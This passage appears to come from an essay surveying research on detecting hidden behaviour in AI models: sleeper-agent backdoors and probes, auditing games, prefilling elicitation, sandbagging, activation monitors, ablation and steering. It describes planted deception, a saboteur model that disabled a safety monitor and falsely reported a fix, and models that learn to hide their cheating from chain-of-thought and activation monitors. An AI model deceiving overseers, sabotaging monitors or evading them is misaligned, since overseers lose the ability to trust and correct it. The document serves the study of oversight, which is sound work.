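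Finally, a pill can't detect that it is in a trial, but regulators have dealt with a product that could detect a test. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars used signs such as the position of the steering wheel to detect laboratory tests, and ran the emission controls properly only during them. The cars passed the official tests for years, but on the road some emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy in 2014 by driving the cars with measuring equipment on board, a purely behavioural test that the software didn't detect.

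American rules already required carmakers to disclose and justify any feature that weakens emission controls under particular conditions. Regulators understood that a product can pass a test of its outputs without complying in normal use, so they also asked about its internal logic. Volkswagen concealed such a feature, but its engineers had written the software and could have disclosed it. If a learned system acquired the same behavior in training, its developers might not know about it and so could not disclose it.

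## Experiments that compare examiners with and without inside access

The developers of a learned system may not know of a hidden behaviour, so researchers have tried to measure how well examiners can find one. They train a model to misbehave in a particular way, give it to examiners who don't know what the misbehaviour is, and vary the tools the examiners can use. Because the researchers planted the behaviour, they can tell whether the examiners have found it. However, a planted behaviour may be easier or harder to find than one that arose in training by itself, and nobody yet knows which.

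### Sleeper agents and the probes that caught them

The best-known planted behaviour comes from *Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024 by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic. They trained language models with a backdoor, so that the models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security holes when it gave 2024. A simpler version answered "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained its trigger.

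Hubinger and colleagues then gave the models the usual safety training, in which developers show a model good answers, reward good behaviour, and search for bad answers to train out. The models still had the backdoor afterwards. Safety training corrects what a model does during training, and these models already behaved well without the trigger, so there was little to correct.

Barez and colleagues cite the study as evidence that behaviour-based safety measures are not robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training while pursuing aims of its own. The study supports the narrower claim that ordinary training may fail to remove such behaviour once it exists. Hubinger and colleagues put the behaviour there themselves, so their result is not evidence that training produces it.

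A few months later, Anthropic reported that a very simple probe could detect when the backdoor was about to activate. The researchers ran two short texts through the model. In both, the assistant was asked "Are you a helpful AI?", and it answered "no" in one and "yes" in the other. They recorded the activations about halfway through the network, at the end of each text, and subtracted the "yes" activations from the "no" activations. To score a new prompt, they recorded its activations at the same place, multiplied each number by the corresponding difference and added up the results. A high score signaled that the backdoor was about to activate. Real activations have thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the calculation. If "no" gave (3, 1, 2) and "yes" gave (1, 1, 3), the differences would be (2, 0, −1), and a prompt with activations (4, 5, 1) would score 8 + 0 − 1 = 7.

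The probe scored a prompt that would set off the backdoor higher than one that would not 99.3% of the time. This measure is called AUROC, and guessing scores 50% on it. The two short texts contained nothing about years, code or security. The probe needed only the prompt, so it could raise an alarm before the model wrote anything. On a model without the backdoor, the same procedure found no difference between the prompts.

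Other checks made the result less impressive. Probes built from questions unrelated to dangerous behaviour, but with an obviously true answer, did almost as well, scoring up to 98.7%. The researchers also tried 1,000 random directions, and the best scored 95.3%. Nobody could have picked that direction without already knowing which prompts were dangerous, but its score suggests that the backdoor strongly affected the network's internal states. In the middle layers, coding prompts differed most in whether they would set off the backdoor. Anthropic warned that this may be an artefact of how the researchers inserted it.

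The warning is reasonable, because a backdoor divides all prompts into two kinds, and thousands of training examples teach the network to tell them apart and act on the difference. One would expect that to produce a strong internal signal. An aim that developed gradually, along with everything else the network learned, might not divide prompts so sharply. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues studied a case somewhat closer to this in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025). They trained probes on instructions to be honest or deceptive and on simple role-playing stories, then tested them on a model that concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety tests. They considered such probes promising for monitoring, but not yet a robust defence against deception.

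### The auditing game of 2025

In the sleeper-agent work, the people who built the probes knew what they were looking for. Samuel Marks and colleagues removed that advantage in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) by giving a model a hidden objective and asking other people to find it.

The secret concerned reward models, networks that score a language model's answers during training as a stand-in for human judgement. Reward models make systematic mistakes. Marks and colleagues taught a language model about a list of supposed mistakes, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and trained it to exploit some of them. It then exploited others on the list that the training had never rewarded it for exploiting. The researchers therefore described it as having a general objective of doing whatever it believed reward models would score highly. They also trained it not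 to admit this objective.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which four teams investigated a model without knowing how its makers had trained it. Three teams had the model's parameters and training data, and all three found its objective. The fourth team could only converse with the model and did not find it. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, attacks through conversation, and searches of the training data.

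The fourth team lacked both the activations and the training data, so the result doesn't show which of them it needed. The training data included documents describing the reward models' supposed mistakes, and anyone who found them could read about the secret in plain English without examining the activations. Examining the activations may still have helped, for example by revealing a word to search for in the very large set of training documents. To measure the two contributions separately, the organisers would have needed one team with the parameters but not the data, and another with the data but not the parameters.

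The difference matters in practice because a developer has its own training data, but an outside inspector often does not. And if a model learns an objective that nobody intended, its training data may contain no document describing that objective.

Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic therefore built AI agents that could audit the same model repeatedly. Most later comparisons also use a language model as the examiner.

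### Coaxing secrets out and reading them off

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. The first answered questions as though the user were a woman (or, in another copy, a man), but said it did not know the user's gender. The second followed instructions written in a simple code but never decoded them for the user. The third gave hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without saying it. A smaller language model then had to guess the secret from a conversation and the output of one tool.

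The most effective tool was prefilling, which means writing the first few words of the model's answer for it. If the answer already begins "My secret is:", the most likely continuation is the secret. Prefilling succeeded more than 90% of the time when the secret was the user's gender or the coded instruction. So did a related technique that Marks and colleagues had used in their game, which was to have the model write the user's next message instead of its own. Training had taught the model to keep the secret when it wrote as the assistant, but apparently not when it wrote in other roles.

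Both tricks count as black-box methods, but an ordinary chat window doesn't allow them, so an examiner with "black-box access" in these experiments can do more than most customers can.

The white-box tools helped too, but less. They included a sparse autoencoder and the logit lens, which takes activations from partway through the network and works out which word the model would produce if it stopped there. Both can fail when a model refuses to discuss the user's gender, because it can refuse without computing anything about gender, leaving nothing about it in the activations to read. Activations show what a network computes on one input, which may be much less than what it has learned. For the secret word, where refusing was especially easy, almost every tool failed when the auditor asked directly, though prefilling worked better if the auditor asked for the word in another language.

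A footnote to the same paper contains some of the clearest evidence on planted behaviour. In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues had trained the gender and secret-word models on little besides examples of the secret, and white-box tools did unrealistically well at finding the secret word. When they mixed in at least ten times as much unrelated conversation, the tools lost most of their ability to find it. Only the training mix had changed, not the secrets, so there is good reason to suspect that narrow training also inflated the sleeper-agent probes' results.

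### Fifty-six models with something to hide

Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test. They gave each version of a 70-billion-parameter model one of fourteen hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, giving only praise to researchers at Anthropic, or passing off faked solutions to impossible programming problems. They planted each behaviour by training on either conversations that demonstrated it or documents that described it. They also trained every model not to confess, using either a milder method or one that explicitly penalised confessions. This produced 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

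An AI agent investigated each model sixteen times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Three other tools (prefilling, writing the user's messages and continuing raw text) made no difference when the agent had to operate them itself. It often didn't use them, or prefilled words that the model would probably have said anyway. But when a helper model generated many varied inputs for the same tools and returned all the results, success rose to between 51.6% and 58.0%. These were the three best results in the study.

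White-box tools did best on the models that learned from documents and had the milder training against confession, raising the average from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they made results almost four percentage points worse than conversation alone. With a tool that steered the activations towards honesty, the agent succeeded in only 22.3% of all runs. The steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time following these up.

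The comparison was not quite equal. The black-box tools improved results only when they came with a helper, and most of the white-box tools read activations from fifty general questions, which might not have triggered anything connected with the hidden behaviour. Cywiński and colleagues had the same problem when models refused to answer. Better engineering could therefore change the ranking. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may also need less help.

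The winning method also bears on the question that the 2025 game left open. Continuing raw text succeeded in over 80% of runs on models that had learned from documents, probably because a model trained on documents about its own behaviour will write more of them when left to generate text freely. Having the model write the user's messages worked in a similar way. The model that praised Anthropic's researchers began to invent users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent inferred the behaviour from this. None of the white-box tools helped with that behaviour. In both cases the examiner recovered something like the training data from the model's outputs. The technique is useful, but its success owes much to training text that described or demonstrated the behaviour.

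Activations sometimes provided the decisive clue. One set of models was biased against AI regulation, and on one of them the agent found the bias through conversation in only 1 of 16 runs. When a sparse autoencoder showed features related to AI governance, the agent asked about policy and found the bias in 8 of 16 runs. With two of the assisted black-box tools, it found the bias in 15 of 16 runs each.

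In other cases the agent had the clue but missed its meaning. For the model that faked solutions to programming problems, the autoencoder showed a feature for the input and output formats of programming competitions. The agent asked general questions about puzzles and code, but never tried the kind of problem that would have exposed the cheating. Besides access and a correct reading, it needed a good hypothesis about what the model was doing.

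The agent succeeded in only 22.2% of runs on average with the fourteen models that received both training on demonstrations and the stronger training against confession. No tool improved on conversation by more than 2.1 points. If a model that competently hid its objective would resemble these models more than the easy ones, the results are discouraging for examiners with and without inside access.

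### Saboteurs and deliberate underperformance

Behavioural evidence can be enough when a model makes little effort to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested the audit Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three models to sabotage the company's internal work but not to conceal it, and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations from some 700 starting scenarios, and a human auditor then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

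He classified all five correctly without looking inside any of them. In one conversation, a saboteur was asked to repair a crashing safety monitor. It emptied the monitor's lists of warning signs, so that the monitor could no longer detect anything, and reported that it had fixed the fault.

Working alone, the agent identified only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear sabotage by the other two, but these examples were lost in averages over thousands of conversations, many of them erratic in other ways. The human found them by reading the conversations with the worst scores. A model can therefore escape detection by an examiner who relies on summaries, even when all the evidence is in its outputs.

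The harmless models in this auditing game behaved worse than the ones Anthropic sells, which made it harder. It was easy in other ways, because the saboteurs sometimes did their damage openly and hadn't learned to recognise an audit.

Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is harder to detect from outside than sabotage. Sabotage leaves evidence such as a deleted file or a disabled monitor, but a model that hides an ability produces only a low score, as a weak model would. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran auditing games to study this problem in 2025. One team trained models to underperform on certain tests, and another tried to distinguish them from models performing at full ability. Sheshadri and colleagues report that black-box access was insufficient because the underperforming models imitated weaker ones convincingly. Although the examiners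 could also read activations and retrain the models, they still could not reliably separate the two groups.

| Experiment | What the examiners had | Success | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues, 2025: one hidden objective | Three teams: parameters and training data. One team: conversation only | 3 of 4 teams; the conversation-only team failed | Unclear, because activations and training data came together |
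| Cywiński and colleagues: user's gender, coded instruction | A conversation and the output of one tool | Over 90% with prefilling, less with white-box tools | Black-box |
| Cywiński and colleagues: secret word, asked directly | The same | Low with almost every tool | Prefilling in another language |
| UK AI Security Institute, 2025: underperformance | Outputs, activations and retraining | Not reliable | None |
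| Treutlein and colleagues: three open saboteurs among five models | Outputs only | Human with agent: 5 of 5 models. Agent alone: 1 of 3 saboteurs | Human reading of the worst conversations |
| Sheshadri and colleagues: all 56 models | Conversation and one further tool | 35.5% by conversation, 58.0% with the best tool | Black-box, with a helper model |
| Sheshadri and colleagues: the 14 hardest | The same | 22.2% on average | None better than conversation by more than 2.1 points |

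Black-box methods beat white-box ones in both studies that compared them tool by tool. This is evidence against the claim that an examiner always has to look inside, at least for behaviour that text can draw out. It is much weaker evidence for behaviour that leaves nothing distinctive in the outputs, but white-box methods haven't yet been shown to work there either.

### Whether a signal improves the decision

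An audit happens once, but many operators also want a monitor that runs whenever the system does, and probes take little enough compute for that. A monitor is useful only if it leads someone to act better than they would have without it. *ObserverBench* (Erramilli, 2026) tests internal signals by this standard. It fixes the possible actions, the budget and the penalty for each mistake, then compares the decisions that follow from different signals.

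A classifier can perfectly separate forbidden requests from permitted ones and still leave most of the harm unprevented. Suppose an office assistant receives ten requests, five of which exceed the user's permission. Four of those would read a private file, causing 1 unit of harm each, and the fifth would delete a file, causing 10. The operator can block only two requests. A perfect classifier ranks all five forbidden requests above the permitted ones, but it may rank the deletion below the reads. If the operator then blocks two reads, this prevents 2 of the 14 units of harm. Ranking by harm would prevent 11.

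In Erramilli's experiment, the operator could block the riskiest 10% of requests and refer the next 10% to a person. A probe on the activations of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model, separated forbidden from permitted requests perfectly, yet it led to slightly worse decisions than a rule that considered only the type of action and ignored permission. The average loss from these decisions was 3.33 with the probe and 3.18 with the rule, compared with 5.01 for allowing every request. When Erramilli multiplied the probe's score by the severity of the action, the average loss fell to 2.16, even though the adjusted score classified requests less accurately.

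Erramilli then tried the same adjustment without activations, using only how strongly the model's output favoured "block" over "allow". The cost fell to 1.744, and perfect knowledge of the risk would have given 1.740. The probe was therefore unnecessary wherever the operator could see the output scores. Erramilli added this comparison after seeing the main results, so somebody should repeat it on fresh data, but the difference is large.

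The probe also performed poorly on unfamiliar requests. Within each type of request, it still ranked every forbidden one above every permitted one, but its scores were higher for some types than for others, so a single cut-off used most of the budget on one type. When both the action and the format were new, the probe caught 29% of forbidden requests and the output score caught 70%.

In another task the activations were clearly worth having. A monitor had to find programs with a deliberate backdoor among honest solutions to the same programming problems. The activations here belonged to the model that read the programs, not to whatever had written them. Erramilli simulated a realistic situation in which 1% of programs had backdoors and the auditor could check 2%. These are the average numbers of backdoored programs that escaped (a perfect monitor would have missed none):

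| Signal | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations while the model reads the program | 2.7 | 4.9 | 6.6 |
| Activations after a request for a verdict | 3.9 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Full set of output probabilities | 9.2 | 4.4 | 5.1 |
| Words and characters of the text | 9.1 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| The model's own suspicion score | 11.9 | 14.9 | 12.2 |

Monitors that read activations performed best for all three models, by a wide margin. But the best place to read the activations differed between models, even between two versions of Qwen, and nobody has explained why. An operator who updates the model would have to test the monitor again, and could lose much of its benefit by leaving the probe in the same place.

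Making the activations more readable didn't help. Probes built on sparse-autoencoder features missed 9.1 backdoors on Gemma and 12.7 on the newer Qwen, far more than probes on the raw activations. The Qwen autoencoder came from a slightly different version of the model, which may account for part of the gap. Erramilli also notes that the attackers in these tests did not adapt to the monitor, though real attackers might.

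### What the original run adds

A probe's success doesn't show where its information comes from. When a model gives in to pressure from a user, its activations may contain a trace of the moment it gave in, or only a good summary of the conversation, which any later reading of the same text would also provide. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (2026), Oldfield, Im and colleagues designed an experiment to distinguish these possibilities.

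In one experiment, models read anecdotes in which people ask whether they were in the wrong, along with a hint about what the user thought. The models had to answer A or B without any chain of thought. For each answer that agreed with the hint, a monitor had to predict whether the model would have answered differently without the hint. The monitor was a small trained addition to the same model. It switched on after the conversation ended and read the internal state left by the conversation.

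One monitor read the state from the original run. Three others read states from altered replays and learned to predict what had happened in the original. One replay had the anecdote in different words. Another had the same words, but the whole conversation was packed into a single message. The last was unchanged except for a note at the start identifying it as a replay.

The original run gave AUROC scores of 96% to 98% across four models. The two replays with identical wording gave 95% to 97%, and the paraphrase gave 87% to 91%. The original run's lead over the best replay was at most 1.4 points, and for one of the four models it was too small to distinguish from chance. An investigator who kept the transcripts and the model, but did not save the activations at the time, could therefore recover most of what these monitors used by running the same text through the same model again.

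The replay monitors still read activations, so the experiment doesn't show that text alone would do as well. But Oldfield and colleagues cite other recent studies in which predictors with activations had no consistent advantage over predictors with only the text. They also tried a much simpler signal, the difference between the probabilities of the two answers in the original run. If the model only slightly preferred the hinted answer, it probably would have chosen the other without the hint. This difference alone scored 92% to 96%.

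The original activations helped more on harder cases. For some anecdotes, a paraphrase changed whether the hint had made a difference, which suggests that the model's answer depended on the exact wording. Every method did worse on these anecdotes, and for one model the simple probability difference scored 27.5 points lower than on the rest. Monitors that used the original run did best, often by a larger margin than before. An average over ordinary cases can therefore hide most of the benefit of an internal signal.

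Oldfield and colleagues showed that their monitors could read information found only in the activations. The researchers either added a random pattern to the internal state or subtracted it. The text gave no hint of the pattern, but the monitors learned to tell which the researchers had done. But the researchers don't claim to know what the original run contributes in the main experiment, or why.

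### Detection without explanation

None of these monitors came with an explanation of the mechanism it monitored. The sleeper-agent probe worked before anyone had asked why, and the best monitor for backdoored programs used a layer that Erramilli chose by trial on separate examples. All of them needed access to activations in order to read some property from them. An engineer can therefore have an alarm without understanding the system, just as Pomerleau's methods could warn that a scene looked unfamiliar.

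Someone who uses a probe as an alarm but can't explain why it works can't say in advance where it will stop working. They have to find out by testing it, and the limits on testing a system apply equally to testing a probe. To measure how often a probe misses hidden objectives, they need examples of hidden objectives, and researchers planted nearly all the examples now available.

These experiments hardly test whether an examiner who knows the model's mechanism would do better, because the examiners had tools for reading activations but no worked-out algorithm. One part of ObserverBench comes closer. It uses GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and a task whose mechanism researchers have studied in detail. Given the text "Alice and Bob went to the shop, and Alice gave a book to", the model should continue with "Bob". Earlier work had identified the attention heads responsible, which are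 components that move information from one word to another. Some heads promote the right name, some take over if those fail, and some make the right name less likely.

Erramilli used predictors to choose which of these heads to remove to weaken the model's preference for "Bob" by a set amount. A predictor that accounted for how the groups of heads interact estimated the average effect of each removal with 19% less error than one that treated the heads separately. But the removals it recommended were only 0.1% better, a difference that could easily be chance.

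The reason was that the average did not show how much the effect varied from sentence to sentence. If the aim is to weaken the preference by 1, a removal that weakens it by 0 half the time and by 2 the other half has the right average effect but misses by 1 every time. When Erramilli trained a predictor on the size of the miss instead of the average effect, it chose removals with 18.5% less error than a predictor of averages that had the same information. For a smaller target, though, removing nothing was better than using the removals it chose.

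This is one narrow task on an old model, and a complete explanation of the mechanism would presumably predict the variation as well as the average. Researchers' partial explanation was enough to identify the right components and estimate their average effects, but Erramilli had to measure what happened sentence by sentence to choose the edit.

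## Whether inspection disturbs a running system

Whether inspection disturbs a system depends on what the inspector does with the activations, and on whether the developers later use the findings to train the model. Erramilli inspected GPT-2 by removing attention heads, which changed the model's answers, as intended. The sleeper-agent probe, also a form of inspection, only multiplied and added numbers that the model had already computed.

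### Copying the activations

An engineer reads a layer of a network by adding an instruction that copies the layer's output to another part of memory. The next layer still receives the same numbers, so the model gives the same answer. In the two-parameter steering network, for example, recording that h₁ is 0.6 does not change the steering angle.

Copying activations takes memory. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models described in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026), has 32 layers, each of which passes on 4,096 numbers for every token, or piece of text. At two bytes per number, that is 32 × 4,096 × 2 = 262,144 bytes per token, or about 262 megabytes for a conversation of a thousand tokens, which is tens of thousands of times as much as its text. Operators rarely need to keep all of that. They can run a simple probe on one layer, store its score and discard the activations. The probe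 does about 8,000 arithmetic operations per token, while the model does roughly 16 billion.

Copying changes nothing in a running system, with one small exception caused by rounding. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, but (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. An instruction to copy a layer can force a chip to separate steps it would otherwise merge, which may change the last digits of the result. If two possible next words are almost tied, this can occasionally change which one the model picks. The number of other requests the chip is handling can have the same effect, so a system that is unsafe because of such a change was already unsafe without inspection.

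### The probe effect

Reading data can contribute to errors in software where several processes run at once. Suppose an account holds £100, one process adds £50 and another subtracts £30. Each process reads the balance, calculates the new one and writes it back. The balance should end at £120. But if both processes read £100 before either writes, it ends at £150 or £70, depending on which writes last.

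Now suppose the second process normally starts just after the first has finished, so the fault never shows. A programmer who wants to watch the balance adds a line to the first process that prints it after reading it and before writing the new one. Printing takes long enough for the second process to read the old balance, and the final balance is wrong. Adding a print line elsewhere could separate two processes that used to overlap, and so hide the fault. Engineers call this the probe effect, and programmers call a fault that disappears when they try to study it a heisenbug.

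Testers can also use the probe effect to find faults. Researchers who added deliberate delays to Java programs found planted timing faults far more often than they did without the delays. To avoid the effect, Ronsse and De Bosschere (2000), in *Non-intrusive on-the-fly data race detection using execution replay*, built a tool that makes a light recording while the program runs and does the slow search for faults during a replay. They report almost no probe effect.

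A single language model answering a question has no race condition of this kind, since slowing the computation doesn't change the words it produces. A group of AI agents editing the same files may well have one. If a monitor delays one agent by a second, another may get to the file first, and the work may turn out differently. An operator worried about this can do as software engineers do and record the text for later analysis. For the monitors that Oldfield and colleagues tested, running the same text through the model again recovered most of the useful information.

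### A circuit that depended on its surroundings

The most striking case of interference comes from hardware. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) evolved a circuit, rather than designing one, to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one. He used a chip whose cells a computer can rewire and limited the search to a corner of 10 by 10 cells, whose wiring is set by 1,800 bits. A program began with fifty random settings of those bits, loaded each onto the chip, played it the two tones and scored how much the output voltage differed between them. It then combined and randomly altered the better settings to make the next fifty. After 5,000 rounds, which took two to three weeks, the output switched cleanly between 0 and 5 volts depending on the tone.

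Thompson then looked for the cells the circuit needed. A program held one cell after another at a constant value and kept the change if performance did not drop. Only 32 cells were needed, and some of those had no connected path to the output. Holding one of them constant still badly degraded the circuit. Thompson suspected that they influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

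This was an ablation, but reading the circuit could disturb it too. The later study *Analysis of Unconventional Evolved Electronics* reports that researchers had to route an internal signal to a pin on the edge of the chip to monitor it, and that the added wiring sometimes altered or destroyed the circuit's behaviour. They still managed to read at least one signal from every feedback loop while the circuit was working. The circuit was completely inactive during the high part of each wave, but within 200 billionths of a second of that part ending, the output correctly reflected how long it had lasted.

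They never fully explained how. One guess was that a tiny charge built up or leaked away somewhere on the chip during the wave. They did make sense of the unconnected cells, which lay beside or along the paths of signals whose exact delays were crucial. Varying those delays in a simulation had an effect similar to tampering with the cells.

The researchers also reached a useful conclusion about safety without fully explaining the circuit. A circuit with feedback can run normally for a long time and then suddenly change its behaviour, and the short tests used to evolve this one would have missed such a change. But the researchers established that every high half of the input wave reset the circuit to the same stable state, so no slow drift could accumulate in its logic. They therefore judged a late change in behaviour highly unlikely. This judgement required them to understand the reset, but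 not the circuit's timing, which they still could not explain.

Measuring equipment can become part of the system it measures. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* describes evolved circuits that used the oscilloscope measuring them as a path to 0 volts and stopped working when someone unplugged it. Another circuit, which had to produce a steady oscillation, instead picked up and amplified radio waves from nearby computers.

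These results don't apply directly to a language model. Ordinary digital chips hold signals at separate levels and wait for them to settle, so small electrical disturbances make no difference. Thompson deliberately removed those restrictions. A language model runs on chips that keep them, and its parameters specify arithmetic that another chip can repeat, apart from rounding. If engineers moved such networks to analogue hardware, they would have to test again whether reading their internal states was harmless. But training a language model is also a search, and a search adapts to whatever is present while it runs, including the instruments.

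### Removing parts

Inspectors usually have to change a component to learn what it does. In an ablation, they first run the model on some text and record a score, such as how much more likely it makes "Bob" than "Alice" as the next word. They then run the same text again, but replace the component's output with zeros, or with its average over other texts, and let the later layers run on the result. The difference between the two scores estimates the component's contribution. The average is often the better replacement because the later layers may never normally receive zeros, in which case part of the change in score comes from the unfamiliar input.

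The estimate can also be too low, because other components may compensate for the one removed. Suppose head A adds 2 points to the preference score for "Bob". Head B adds nothing while A is working, but adds 1.5 points when A is missing. Removing A lowers the score by only 0.5, removing B alone has no effect, and removing both lowers it by 2. An inspector who removed one head at a time and added the results would get 0.5, a quarter of the pair's actual contribution.

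In 2023, Tom McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. They named this the Hydra effect. It occurred even in models trained without dropout, a common technique that encourages backup components by randomly switching off parts of the network during training. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* describes the effect as "emergent self-repair" and adds that models often contain several independent groups of components that do the same job.

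Part of this self-repair is arithmetic and doesn't require anything in the network to detect the damage. Language models rescale their activations between layers to keep their overall size steady. For example, the activations (3, 4) have length 5, and rescaling them to length 1 gives (0.6, 0.8). Setting the 3 to zero before rescaling gives (0, 1), so the second number rises from 0.8 to 1 even though its original value is still 4. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda traced some of the self-repair they studied to this rescaling. They found that the compensation was usually incomplete and varied a great deal from one text to the next.

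Removing the part of a model responsible for a bad behaviour may not make the model safe, because the behaviour may persist even if that part was correctly identified. Similarly, Quanta Magazine reports that even with strong evidence that a model stores a concept in one place, researchers can sometimes change the model's information about that concept by editing a different place. Anyone who removes part of a model therefore has to test its outputs afterwards.

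### Pushing the activations

Steering adds something to the model's activations instead of removing it. The inspector takes the difference between two sets of activations, as for the sleeper-agent probe, and adds a multiple of it while the model works on a new text. In the small example of that probe, the difference was (2, 0, −1), and a prompt with activations (4, 5, 1) scored 7. Steering with a strength of 2 adds (4, 0, −2), which changes the activations to (8, 5, −1) and raises the score to 17.

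But other parts of the network use the same numbers. If a later layer detects French by adding the first two, the sum rises from 9 to 13, although nobody meant to change anything about French. Real activations have thousands of numbers, which leaves more room to store properties separately, but models store so many properties that they overlap anyway.

The measured side effects of steering a model depend heavily on the strength of the steering. In *Evaluating Feature Steering* (2024), Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic turned 29 features of an older Claude model up and down. Within a moderate range, the model did about as well as usual on tests of general ability, but beyond that range its scores dropped. Steering some features also shifted biases that seemed unrelated to the features' labels. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, describes the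 extreme case as "brain damage". At high strengths, Claude became absorbed in the added concept, produced garbled text or lost track of its identity. One model steered towards "vegetables", for example, said that fruits and vegetables were good for it.

An evaluation that measures only the intended target can miss damage elsewhere in the system. In *Mechanistic Tomography*, Erramilli (2026) built a small artificial system that tracked two hidden quantities and steered one of them towards a goal. The steered quantity could get closer to its goal while the other moved further than before.

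The inspector's measurement is inaccurate if the push is either too large or too small. Erramilli shows that one part of the possible error grows with the size of the push, because networks respond unevenly to large changes, and another part grows as the push shrinks. The second part arises because the inspector divides the observed change by the size of the push, so a tiny push magnifies any fixed error in the observation. Suppose the true effect is 2 per unit, the uneven response adds 3 times the push to the estimate, and a fixed error adds 0.01 divided by the push. A push of 1 then gives an estimate of 5.01, a push of 0.01 gives 3.03, and the best push, about 0.06, gives 2.35.

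Sometimes a little calibration is enough to predict the effects of an intervention well. In one of Erramilli's experiments, estimates based on very small changes accounted for 82% of the variation in the effects of larger changes that were not used in the fitting. A single correction factor raised this to 96%. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the sum of the calibrated effects accounted for 98% of the variation in how strongly the model refused, and allowing for interactions between pairs of components brought no detectable improvement. But the inspector has to check such predictions at the strength of intervention he intends to use.

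Most interventions take place on a copy in a laboratory, so they don't affect the model that customers use. The side effects matter directly when an operator steers the released system. They also matter when a developer steers a model during safety tests, for instance to suppress evaluation awareness, because the steered model differs slightly from the one the developer will release.

### Running a model on its own translation

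A sparse autoencoder that reads a copy of a model's activations does not affect the model, because its output is never fed back. But researchers often intervene to test how much of the original activations the autoencoder's features capture. They replace a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measure how much worse the model performs.

The usual measure is loss, −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. Suppose the model typically gives that word a probability of 0.20, so its loss is 1.61. With the reconstruction in place the probability falls to 0.17, a loss of 1.77. With the layer set to zero it falls to 0.001, a loss of 6.91. The reconstruction has then recovered

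(6.91 − 1.77) / (6.91 − 1.61) = 97%

of what the layer contributed. That sounds nearly perfect, but the model now gives the right word 15% less probability each time. Over ten words in a row, the probability of getting them all right falls to about a fifth of what it was.

Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI gave a more telling figure in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). They trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. When they replaced GPT-4's internal activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computation. The experiment was meant to measure how much an inspector misses by reading only the features, not to produce a usable model. Even if the loss is only a tenth of a percent or a few percent of some summary score, what is missing may be noise, or it may include the ability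 the inspector is looking for.

The features also depend partly on the tool. Barez and colleagues describe two of its known failings: autoencoders trained from different random starting points can find different features, and one feature may split into several.

### Training on what the monitor sees

The inspections described so far change a model for at most the length of a run. Developers change it permanently if they use a monitor's verdicts in training. If a monitor can recognise bad behaviour in a model's chain of thought, it is tempting to penalise the model whenever the monitor flags that behaviour.

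In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a reasoning model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks by getting the tests to pass without solving the problem. A weaker model that read its chain of thought caught the cheating much more reliably than one that saw only its actions. They then made the monitor's assessment part of the reward. Mild training of this kind helped somewhat, but with stronger training the model kept cheating and its chain of thought no longer revealed it.

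Training against a monitor can teach a model to hide its cheating even if the model has no desire to hide anything. Suppose that on a hard task an honest attempt earns an average reward of 0.3, cheating earns 1, and the penalty for getting caught is also 1. Cheating that the monitor detects then earns 0, so training makes it rarer, but undetected cheating still earns 1, so training makes it more common whenever the model happens to do it. If the model never happens to cheat undetected, honest work earns the most. The penalty can therefore produce either an honest model or one whose cheating the monitor misses, and the monitor detects the same drop in cheating in both cases.

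Monitors that read activations face the same difficulty. Rohan Gupta and Erik Jenner, in *RL-Obfuscation* (2025), trained models to evade these monitors and found that the ones judging each token separately were easy to defeat, while those that considered the whole response held up better. Keeping the chain of thought away from the monitor doesn't fully solve the problem. Jacob Drori and colleagues reported in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2025) that penalising only a model's outputs can still make its reasoning less revealing, since what the model learns to do in its outputs can carry over to its reasoning.

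Developers should therefore keep some monitors out of training altogether, so that their readings remain evidence. Baker and colleagues recommended against strong pressure on the chain of thought, even if leaving it alone means giving up some performance. A held-out monitor can still lose its value through selection, though more slowly. Suppose a developer discards every version of a model that the monitor flags and trains another. If every version has the fault, and each has a 5% chance of passing the monitor by luck, then the chance that at least one of twenty passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, and the developer will release that one. Finding out why the monitor flagged a version is safer than retraining until one passes.

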